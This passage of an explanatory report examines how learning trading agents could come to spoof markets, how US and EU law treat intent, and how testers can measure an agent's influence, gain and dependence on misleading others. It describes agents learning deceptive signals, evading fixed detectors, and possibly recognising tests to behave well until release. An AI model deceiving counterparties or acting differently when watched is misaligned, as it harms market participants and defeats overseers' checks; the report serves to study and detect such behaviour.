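Knowing who placed each order helps even more. An honest account that sends 1,000 sequences sets off one false alarm on average, while an account that spoofs in a tenth of its sequences sets off about 100. The comparison works only if false alarms fall on honest accounts at random. They often don't, because a market maker whose normal business resembles spoofing will set off the alarm repeatedly.

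### Language models given ordinary trading tasks

Brokers such as Robinhood now let customers' AI agents place and cancel orders. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested such agents and the controls around them. In 1,680 simulated sessions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 either bought a fixed quantity cheaply or acted as market makers. Hand-written rules checked for large orders that a model cancelled soon after trading on the other side of the market, and for trades in which a model was both buyer and seller.

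Every alert was of the second kind. Each time, a model had placed a new order that matched one of its own, apparently by accident. Without any controls, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. That fell to 2 of 30 when its instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Haiku did it in 3 of 240 sessions.

This is mildly reassuring about these two models, but it is weak evidence about learned spoofing. Each session lasted 12 minutes, with one decision a minute, and the models, unlike Byrd's trader, did not learn from their profits. In a separate trial, Sonnet refused all 240 times it was asked to design a spoofing strategy that would escape the rules, but a refusal in words doesn't show what the model would do after training on profit.

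In 600 of the sessions, the controls capped a model's unfilled orders on each side at twice the market's usual depth. The rules against large cancelled orders required three times that depth to trigger an alert, so, as Nandi and colleagues prove, they could never trigger one under this cap. Another 480 sessions had lighter controls, and the remaining 600 had none. Even if those 600 were all independent, finding no spoofing in them would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.5%.

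The detectors also had problems. Nandi and colleagues searched for order patterns that profited from the simulated market's reactions without breaking the hand-written rules, then compared three detectors on those patterns and on scripted honest traders.

| Detector | Large market maker flagged | Other honest traders flagged | Searched patterns flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 | 0 of 2,400 |
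| Order-to-trade ratio | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 | 1,816 of 2,400 |
| Learned detector | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 | 2,400 of 2,400 |

The learned detector looks best, but it was trained on random patterns from the same family as those in the test. All of its false alarms flagged one trader, a large market maker that often replaced its quotes. A compliance team would receive an alert about that trader in about three sessions out of twenty, even if the trader was honest.

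Adaptive strategies can defeat a fixed detector, as the first row shows, but evading detection may make them less effective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes work by Wang and Wellman in which spoofing adapted to escape successively better detectors but lost some of its effect. Similarly, a spammer who misspells words to get past a filter ends up with a weaker message.

### The American test of intent

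No detector in the table measures intent, which American law on spoofing requires. The statute covering futures and swaps defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...". In its guidance, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates those markets, interprets this as requiring intent "beyond recklessness", so reckless, careless or accidental conduct doesn't count.

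In other ways the test is broad. A single order can be enough, even if part of it was filled. Several trade groups wanted the definition to cover only traders who meant to mislead others and profit from it, but the CFTC kept intent to cancel as the test. A trader can therefore break the rule without influencing anyone. The CFTC distinguishes spoofing from honest cancellation by considering market conditions at the time, the trader's pattern of orders and how often they were filled.

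García Arenas's market maker shows how fine the distinction is. Its large bid fits the definition well when it is averse to holding shares, because it then prefers that the bid not trade. Without that aversion, it would be willing to buy with the same bid, so it arguably has no intent to cancel before execution.

Suppose a firm trains a program only to make a profit, and the program learns to spoof. Under Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, we might say the program intended others to raise their bids, but a prosecutor can't charge a program. The legal question is then whether somebody at the firm intended the cancellations, and a developer who only asked for profit may not have. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) reports the legal scholar Scopino's view that under American rules the builder of such a program may escape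 responsibility.

A neighbouring rule forbids "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading in the closing period, when an exchange sets its official settlement price. The CFTC describes recklessness as a departure from ordinary care so great that it is hard to believe the person didn't know what they were doing. It adds that a trader who places orders in that period intending to cancel them can break both this rule and the spoofing ban. A firm that ignored obvious signs of spoofing might therefore be liable for orders its program placed just before the close, but not for the same orders placed earlier in the day.

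Shares come under different laws, mainly the anti-fraud section of the 1934 Securities Exchange Act and the wire fraud statute. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) discusses both and identifies proof of intent as a central difficulty when an algorithm develops manipulation by itself. Recklessness can be enough under the securities rule. A court decision that the CFTC cites extends recklessness to cases where the danger of misleading investors was so obvious that the person must have been aware of it.

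### The European test of misleading signals

*Order and Trade Data Analysis in Recent Spoofing Investigations* (2024) explains that neither the EU nor the UK has a specific offence of spoofing, and that both treat it as a form of market manipulation. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation (2014) defines manipulation to include any order that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A trader's only defence is to show that they had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. The regulation mentions algorithmic strategies and cancelled orders.

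This part of the definition doesn't mention intent, so it fits the profit-trained program much better. It would also cover both bids that García Arenas's market maker displays, if they give a misleading signal.

But someone still has to decide what makes a signal misleading. The false bid is a real offer, and anyone quick enough could sell to it. It misleads because its owner doesn't want the shares, so deciding whether it is misleading still involves a question very like intent. A court could answer that question from behaviour, for instance by checking whether the program withdraws its large bids whenever they are about to trade. The EU lists signs of this kind in the regulation's annex for investigators to consider, but adds that they don't necessarily amount to manipulation in themselves.

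Under the regulation, spreading false information about a share also counts as manipulation if the person "knew, or ought to have known" that it was false. A firm whose program posted about a sale of 10,000 shares that never happened, as the program in Byrd's experiment did, could hardly claim that it had no way to check. The regulation also covers any behaviour that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark, which would include the manipulator in Shearer and Rauterberg's experiment, even though it changed nobody's beliefs.

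Dropping the intent requirement is harder in criminal cases. European prosecutors usually have to prove a guilty state of mind, according to *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime*, which considers replacing that requirement with a test of harm to the market.

### Manipulation outside markets

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique also impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

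The words "or the effect" extend the ban to systems whose makers did not intend to distort anyone's behaviour, although "purposefully" suggests that manipulative techniques must be intended. The ban fits a spoofing program poorly, because the act protects people's decisions and the spoofer mostly misleads other programs. It better fits the chatbot therapist that Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to encourage some users' addictions without being told to and could seriously harm a real user.

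American consumer law also puts less weight on intent than the spoofing statute does. Carroll and colleagues, citing Willis, report that most state and federal rules on deceptive trade don't require intent, but courts still treat proof of it as important evidence. A company whose chatbot learned to deceive customers might therefore break the law without meaning to, yet be harder to sue successfully than one whose managers had planned the deception by email.

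### Can rules based on intent survive?

Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman argue that rules based on intent will fail against algorithms that learn to manipulate. A firm can train a program to make a profit without specifying how, then truthfully deny that anyone meant to place a false order. Where recklessness isn't enough to establish liability, such rules also give firms a reason not to examine what their programs do.

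One reply is that a firm is no longer ignorant once its own surveillance shows that a program keeps displaying large orders and withdrawing them after selling. Managers who then leave the program running have accepted those cancellations as part of their business, and a court could reasonably infer intent from that decision. Published research also makes a firm's surprise less believable. After Byrd's experiment, a firm that gives a program the same actions and reward has good reason to look for spoofing.

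The way a firm trained its program may also be evidence. A program is unlikely to discover manipulation from recorded prices alone, as Mizuta also argues, so a prosecutor could ask why the firm trained its program against simulated traders who react to it. But the firm would have a good answer, because it needs the same kind of simulation to test whether the program spoofs.

Duties to test and supervise avoid some of this difficulty, because the firm is at fault for failing to check its program, regardless of intent. Nandi and colleagues describe several that already exist. American brokers that give customers access to markets must apply controls before an order reaches the exchange. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, requires firms to supervise their business and suggests that someone other than the code's developers test trading algorithms. European standards cover testing methods,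 surveillance and the replay of past orders.

The effect of these duties depends on how the tests are run. A firm could record a perfect score by running short sessions with a model that hasn't yet learned from profit, under controls that make an alert impossible. A useful test would use the program as trained, let it trade long enough to carry out a whole sequence, and record the orders that the controls rejected.

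Programs that continue to learn after release need more than one test. *The Agentic Regulator* argues that banks' usual procedure of approving a model once and reviewing it periodically assumes that the model stays the same. It proposes four layers of supervision: software that runs beside each model and can act within milliseconds, controls across the whole firm, regulators' own agents watching anonymised data from many firms, and independent auditors. The third layer could reveal patterns that no single firm can see. The base-rate problem would also be worst there, because that layer would search the largest number of honest trades.

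A test of market harm would go furthest, because it would make the firm's state of mind irrelevant. But honest trading can also move prices against other people, as the pension fund's purchases do. American futures law has one rule that the CFTC reads as requiring no intent. It forbids buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid. The rule works because an exchange can check the trade against the displayed prices. Spoofing can't be checked this way, because a false order and an honest one can be identical until the trader cancels, and honest traders also cancel orders.

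Carroll and colleagues cite Huang's warning that removing intent from criminal law in particular is not straightforward. A test based on harm therefore seems better suited to civil penalties and orders to switch a program off than to prison sentences. The law could use harm to decide whether to step in and still consider intent when deciding how severely to punish.

It would also suit dangers that involve no false orders. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Learning programs can cause all of these without anyone intending it, so a regulator who waits for proof of intent may be unable to act.

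Supervisors could also ask for a copy of the program, which order records don't contain. They could then run it in a simulated market where nobody reacts to its orders and see whether it still places them.

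## Testing an agent by removing its influence

If a program keeps displaying large false bids in a market where nobody reacts to them, it may have another use for them, or it may not have had time to learn that they no longer work. If it stops, the reactions probably mattered, though it may also have detected the test. A single run can't settle this, but a series of experiments on a copy of the program can answer three questions that order records leave open:

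1. Do the agent's actions change what others believe or do?
2. Does the agent earn more because of that change?
3. Does it end up with a different policy after retraining, or after time to adapt, with the belief route cut?

A yes to the first establishes influence, a yes to the second gain, and a yes to the third dependence.

### Measuring influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure influence by comparing two sets of probabilities. One describes how a second agent responds to what the first agent did. The other describes how it would respond on average, given everything the first agent might have done instead. In situation s, the influence of action a is

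Σ_b p(b | a, s) log [p(b | a, s) / p(b | s)]

where the sum runs over the possible responses b, and p(b | s) averages over the first agent's possible actions, weighted by how often it takes them.

Suppose an agent displays a large bid half the time. Another trader buys with probability 0.8 when the bid is there and 0.4 when it isn't, so the overall probability of buying is 0.6. Displaying the bid then has an influence of 0.8 log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. If the trader ignored the bid, the influence would be zero.

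Weighting actions by how often the agent takes them can hide a strong effect. If the agent displays the bid 99% of the time, the average rises to 0.796 and the measured influence of the bid drops to about 0.00005, although the bid still doubles the chance of a purchase. An outside tester should therefore choose which actions to compare and give each enough weight, instead of relying on the agent's own action frequencies.

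Jaques and colleagues used the measure as a reward. In one of their games, agents collect apples but can see only part of the map. One agent with the influence reward learned to move only when it was pursuing an apple, so a neighbour could tell from its movements that there were apples out of view. The agent helped its neighbour by changing what the neighbour believed, but it would earn the same reward for a misleading movement, or for blocking a doorway.

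Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent might influence others' actions uncooperatively, but they argue that influential messages must be useful, because a listener who learns from its own reward can ignore useless ones. That is too optimistic if a channel mixes true and false messages. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, simulated traders kept reading an order book that contained false bids, because the rest of the book was informative.

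Informative messages don't prove influence either. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, in which an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what the receiver does. They trained pairs of agents to exchange messages and then choose actions, with a new table of payoffs in every round. The messages revealed something about the sender's next action, which looked like communication. But the senders' original messages remained just as informative when, throughout training, the researchers replaced each one with a random message before it reached the receiver.

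Each agent's messages became related to its actions by accident, because it used the same internal layers to choose both. When the agents used separate networks for messages and actions, the relationship nearly disappeared. Changing a message made almost no difference to the other agent's action in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. Someone who only read the messages could have wrongly concluded that one agent was steering the other.

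A test can also miss influence that exists. Suppose a message leads the receiver to choose the left-hand action in half the games and the right-hand action in the other half, depending on the payoffs. Averaged over all games, the message seems to have no effect. Testers therefore need to change the message while holding the rest of the situation fixed.

To find out whether influence misleads, they also need to know the truth. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, define belief misalignment as

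(listener's total error after − listener's total error before) / number of the speaker's messages

The total error is the distance between the listener's belief and the truth, summed over a list of facts. For example, a house has a garden but no garage, and a buyer starts out 50% sure of each. After two messages from the seller, the buyer is 80% sure of the garden and 90% sure of the garage. The error falls from 0.5 to 0.2 for the garden and rises from 0.5 to 0.9 for the garage, so the total rises from 1.0 to 1.1, giving a score of 0.05.

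A measure of how far the buyer's beliefs moved would count the true information about the garden as well as the lie about the garage. Belief misalignment avoids this, but it lets the truth offset most of the lie, so a tester should also report each belief separately.

People rated 60 dialogues for deception. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the total movement in beliefs and 0.67 for a count of deceptive messages. Sixty dialogues are too few to establish that belief misalignment tracks the ratings better than total movement does. The listener's beliefs also came from a language model, so the results don't show what a human buyer would have believed. Like Mirakhor's deception score, the measure needs a control, which in this case would be a second conversation with an honest or silent seller.

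### Measuring the gain

The agent's gain from influence is its return (its total reward) when others respond, minus its return when they don't:

gain = average over ω of [R(π, responsive, ω) − R(π, unresponsive, ω)]

Here π is the agent's policy, and ω stands for the random events, such as news and the arrival of traders. Both are the same in the two runs.

Suppose an agent trades on three simulated days. The experimenters run each day twice, once with the agent's unfilled orders visible to other traders and once with them hidden. The numbers are invented.

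| Day | Orders visible | Orders hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | $340 | $300 | $40 |
| Bad news | −$210 | −$240 | $30 |
| No news | $45 | −$5 | $50 |
| Average | $58 | $18 | $40 |

The agent gains $40 a day from the reactions to its orders. Chance would typically move the average of three daily differences between the two versions by about $6. If the experimenters had run the two versions on different days, chance would typically have moved the gap by more than $200, and they would have learned almost nothing from three days. Byrd's experiment with posts about stocks had this kind of noise.

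The unresponsive version should change as little as possible. Other traders must still react to news and completed trades, and the exchange must still fill the agent's orders when another order matches them. Taking away the agent's ability to place bids, as with Byrd's restricted trader, also removes honest uses of the order book. The simulation should fix each trader's random choices in advance, because otherwise one extra order could change all the later random choices and the two runs would no longer match.

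An agent can have a positive gain without deceiving anyone. For example, a genuine bid can attract a seller who would otherwise have stayed away, and the agent would lose that trade if the bid were hidden. The gain is evidence of exploitation only when the beliefs that produced it had become less accurate.

Comparing two differently trained agents is a poor substitute for removing an agent's influence. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model playing a house seller to avoid misleading buyers. Its belief misalignment was 0.11, against 0.49 for an ordinary chat model, and its task reward was 0.40, against 0.53. The reward may have been lower because of the training itself, not because the model misled buyers less. Another version, trained to maximise task reward, also scored 0.40, though it misled buyers about as much as the ordinary model did.

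### Tracing the paths to reward

Before retraining an agent, it helps to know how its decision could affect its reward. A causal influence diagram shows each possible route as a path of arrows from the decision to the reward. For a spoofer, one path runs through other traders' beliefs and another through fees. An arrow into the decision shows what the agent can observe when it chooses.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define an incentive to control a variable X. Roughly, an agent has this incentive if its average reward under an optimal policy would change when X is given the value it would have had under a different decision, while everything else still follows from the original decision.

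For example, a feed shows a user a recipe that the user has a 30% chance of clicking. A furious political post would have made the user angrier, and an angrier user would have a 36% chance of clicking the same recipe. The change in mood alone can therefore raise the chance of a click by 6 percentage points. In a simulation, experimenters can measure this effect by copying the angrier mood into the run with the recipe. This isolates one variable, whereas hiding all of an agent's orders may remove several effects at once.

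For an agent that makes a single decision, Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward. Choosing a whole policy can count as a single decision, so the result can apply there too. The absence of such a path rules out an incentive whatever numbers are used in the diagram, but a path shows only that some numbers would create one. The actual numbers may not. For instance, if traders have no money to bid with, the spoofer can't profit from their expectations.

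The diagram can't show how strong an incentive is, and the proof is reliable only if the arrows are correct. If a company forgets that its retention team picks the model with the most returning users, its diagram will leave out a path from users' beliefs to the model's reward.

Everitt and colleagues also use the diagram to redesign a recommender. The remedy discussed earlier, rewarding it for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, removes the path through changed opinions but keeps the incentive to choose posts the user would like. The prediction has to treat each post as if it were the only one on offer, because a model that had learned how earlier posts change people would restore the path.

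### Training with the path closed

*Path-specific objectives* generalise this redesign. They reward an agent for the effects of its actions along some paths, and calculate the rest of the reward as if a protected variable had developed without the agent's influence. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* illustrates this with an agent fetching an ice cream. The agent gets a reward of 1 for taking the long route and 10 for taking the short one, but someone is standing on the short route, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in to get the reward of 10.

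The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way. If the person falls into the river anyway, even if the agent accidentally knocked them in, the agent takes the short way. It can respond to the person's position but has no reason to change it.

The same method can test whether an agent's policy depends on its influence. Experimenters train one agent normally and another with the path of influence closed, and any systematic difference between their policies must come from that path. This would directly test Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering.

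*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* trained both versions in a small signalling game. The player is strong in 90% of games and weak in the rest. It either defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees only that choice decides whether to attack. The player earns 2 points if it isn't attacked, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent attacks whenever the player retreats, because only a weak player would have a reason to retreat.

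A weak player earns 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so the ordinary agent learned to defend every time. When the researchers removed the effect of the agent's choice on the opponent, that choice determined only whether it earned the 1 for the suitable action, and it learned to retreat when weak. This change shows that the false signal, defending when weak, depended on the opponent's response.

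In a second game, one player knows a number and reports it to another, who bets on it. The first player usually earns more when the bet is right, but 10% of the time it earns more when the bet is wrong in a particular way. It can earn reward only by influencing the bet, so removing that influence left it with nothing to learn, and it stopped making honest reports as well as false ones. A change in policy is therefore evidence that an agent depends on influence, but that influence may be honest. A simulator with access to the number could separate honest influence from deception by blocking only the false reports.

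The researchers' alternative, shielding, starts with an honest policy and accepts a better one only if the new policy passes an automatic check for deception. In the second game, shielding produced the best honest policy. But the check examined every possible situation, which is practical only in very small games.

An agent may continue to influence people even without an incentive to do so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* also used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, and removed the site's incentive to change users' interests while leaving it free to earn their loyalty. Closing the path through users' interests slowed the change in those interests with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. Recommending articles at random also changed their interests. Context swapping slowed the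 change at first but eventually led to more of it. The answer to the third question can therefore be no while the answer to the first is yes, so a regulator who cares about the users has to ask both.

Closing a path usually requires a simulator as well, because it depends on how users' interests would have developed without the agent. Beyond a single step, experiments on real users can't determine this without further assumptions. The researchers suggest running a trusted default policy in the simulation, assuming a rule for how interests change naturally, or, most crudely, holding the interests fixed.

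### Guaranteeing the outcome instead

Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intention instead provides the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. In the trials where GPT-4 had to make a user say "banana", it stopped hinting once the user had mentioned a banana, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple instead. The apple control rules out the possibility that any mention of fruit would have stopped the hints.

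Guaranteeing one outcome may not be enough if the agent has several reasons to act. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her taxes, but would not donate for only one of these benefits. If experimenters tilted the order book for García Arenas's market maker, it might still place its large bid, because it can also earn money if the bid trades. They would have to guarantee both outcomes at once, and checking every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of possible reasons grows.

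Ward and colleagues also apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. In the usual training levels, the coin is always at the far right. Other researchers had found that the trained agent ran to the right even when they put the coin directly in front of it. By the behavioural test, the agent didn't intend to get the coin, although its training was meant to teach it to. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course to collect them.

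Retraining and adaptation can therefore give different answers. The coin helped to produce the first agent's habit of running right, so training without a coin might well have produced a different policy. But the finished policy no longer responds to where the coin is. Retraining helps a developer choose a reward, because it shows what behaviour that reward tends to produce. A supervisor deciding whether a released program is safe needs to know what its behaviour depends on now, which can be tested by changing the finished agent's surroundings.

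### Testing platforms from outside

Researchers can rarely retrain a commercial ranking system, but they can measure how much power it has over its users. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define that power as the largest average change a firm could cause in its participants by changing its algorithm:

P = max over f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

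Here z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the firm made change f, and dist is the distance between them. For clicks on one search result, the distance might be 1 if f changes whether the user clicks and 0 if it doesn't.

A firm with no performative power has to take its users as they are, much as a small farmer has to take the market price of wheat. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction* that, under certain conditions, a firm can gain at most a constant times its performative power, P, from steering people. In a simple model, a monopoly has the most power, personalisation increases a firm's power, and two firms with interchangeable services have none.

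*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this power on Google and Bing without either company's help. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their results, search by search, during about 57,000 ordinary searches over five months. Moving Google's first result down one place cut clicks on it by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, clicks fell by 66%.

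Hardt and Mendler-Dünner estimate how much search traffic Google could redirect from a competing shopping site. Suppose 80% of the site's search traffic comes from Google, and 70% of that arrives while the site is among the top two results. They take the average effect at those positions to be 0.8 × 66%, or about 53%. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or roughly 30%, of the site's search traffic.

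This is excellent evidence of influence over behaviour, but it doesn't show how much of that influence depends on what people believe. People may click on the first result because they trust Google to put the best one there, or because they never look further down. A follow-up experiment could tell some users that the order was random. If they still preferred the first result, trust would explain little of the effect.

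The experiment also gives only a lower bound on performative power, because Google could make many changes that the extension didn't try. Browser experiments can therefore show that a platform is powerful, but ruling out a large benefit from steering would take an upper bound, which they don't provide.

To test for dependence, researchers would need the company's cooperation. The company could train a second ranking model on Everitt and colleagues' predicted clicks and compare how the two models rank items for the same users. If the rankings hardly differed, changed opinions could not be contributing much to the first model's choices. If they differed, the company would still have to rule out ordinary prediction errors in the second model.

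### Where the tests can go wrong

A simulator may get people's responses wrong, and running it for longer won't fix that. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a result that splits the loss from relying on a model of people's responses into two parts. The statistical part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so four times as much data halves it. The other part comes from assuming the wrong kind of response, and more data doesn't reduce it.

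They also criticise the common assumption that everyone is perfectly rational and knows the rule used to judge them. In such a model, everyone close enough to a loan threshold makes the effort to cross it, and everyone slightly further away does nothing. Real responses seldom change so abruptly. If all the traders in a simulated market reacted at exactly the same order-book imbalance, an agent could learn to place bids just large enough to reach it, and the experiment would overstate the agent's gain. Testers should repeat the experiment with several plausible response rules and report how much the result changes.

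Lowe and colleagues warn against simply switching off a message channel after training, because neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on. Reward could therefore drop even if the messages had carried no useful information. Replacing each message with a real one from another run keeps the inputs similar to those in training.

A capable agent may recognise a test, for instance because nobody ever reacts to its orders as traders in a real market would, and it might then behave well until release. This is a particular problem for the third question, because an agent has to detect that other traders no longer react before it can adapt. If it stops spoofing, it may have learned that spoofing is no longer profitable, or it may have inferred that someone is watching. Experimenters could make other traders unresponsive for some of the time in an otherwise normal market, and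 check whether the agent resumes spoofing when the reactions return. It should resume if it had only learned what is profitable. If it stays honest, it might have guessed that the test was still running, or it might just have stopped trying false orders.

An agent can also keep a habit after its cause has gone. Suppose the Q-learner's misleading order, which costs 2 and has a stored value of 2.5, now leads only to an honest sale worth 0. At a learning rate of 0.5, the order's value falls below that of selling honestly after two more attempts, but at 0.01 this takes 81. Someone who ended the test after 50 attempts would see the slower learner still placing the order and could wrongly conclude that it didn't depend on other traders' reactions. A program that no longer learns would keep placing the order indefinitely, so only retraining could reveal the dependence.

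Retraining has its own source of error, because the same training can produce different policies. In one of Krueger and colleagues' experiments, the same Q-learner ended up cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. At that rate, two identically trained copies would end up with different policies about 44% of the time. A tester who trained one copy with the route open and one with it closed could therefore conclude very little from a difference between them, and might need to train dozens of each.

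Finally, two different goals can produce the same behaviour in every test. In the original CoinRun levels, an agent that seeks the coin makes the same moves as one that seeks the right-hand edge, so testers can't distinguish them however many of those levels they run. Similarly, one trading program might avoid false bids because they are unprofitable, and another because surveillance software is running. If the software runs during every test, the two programs' records will be identical. Moving the coin distinguished the two goals in the game, and switching off the surveillance might distinguish the two programs, but testers can only try such a change if they think of it.
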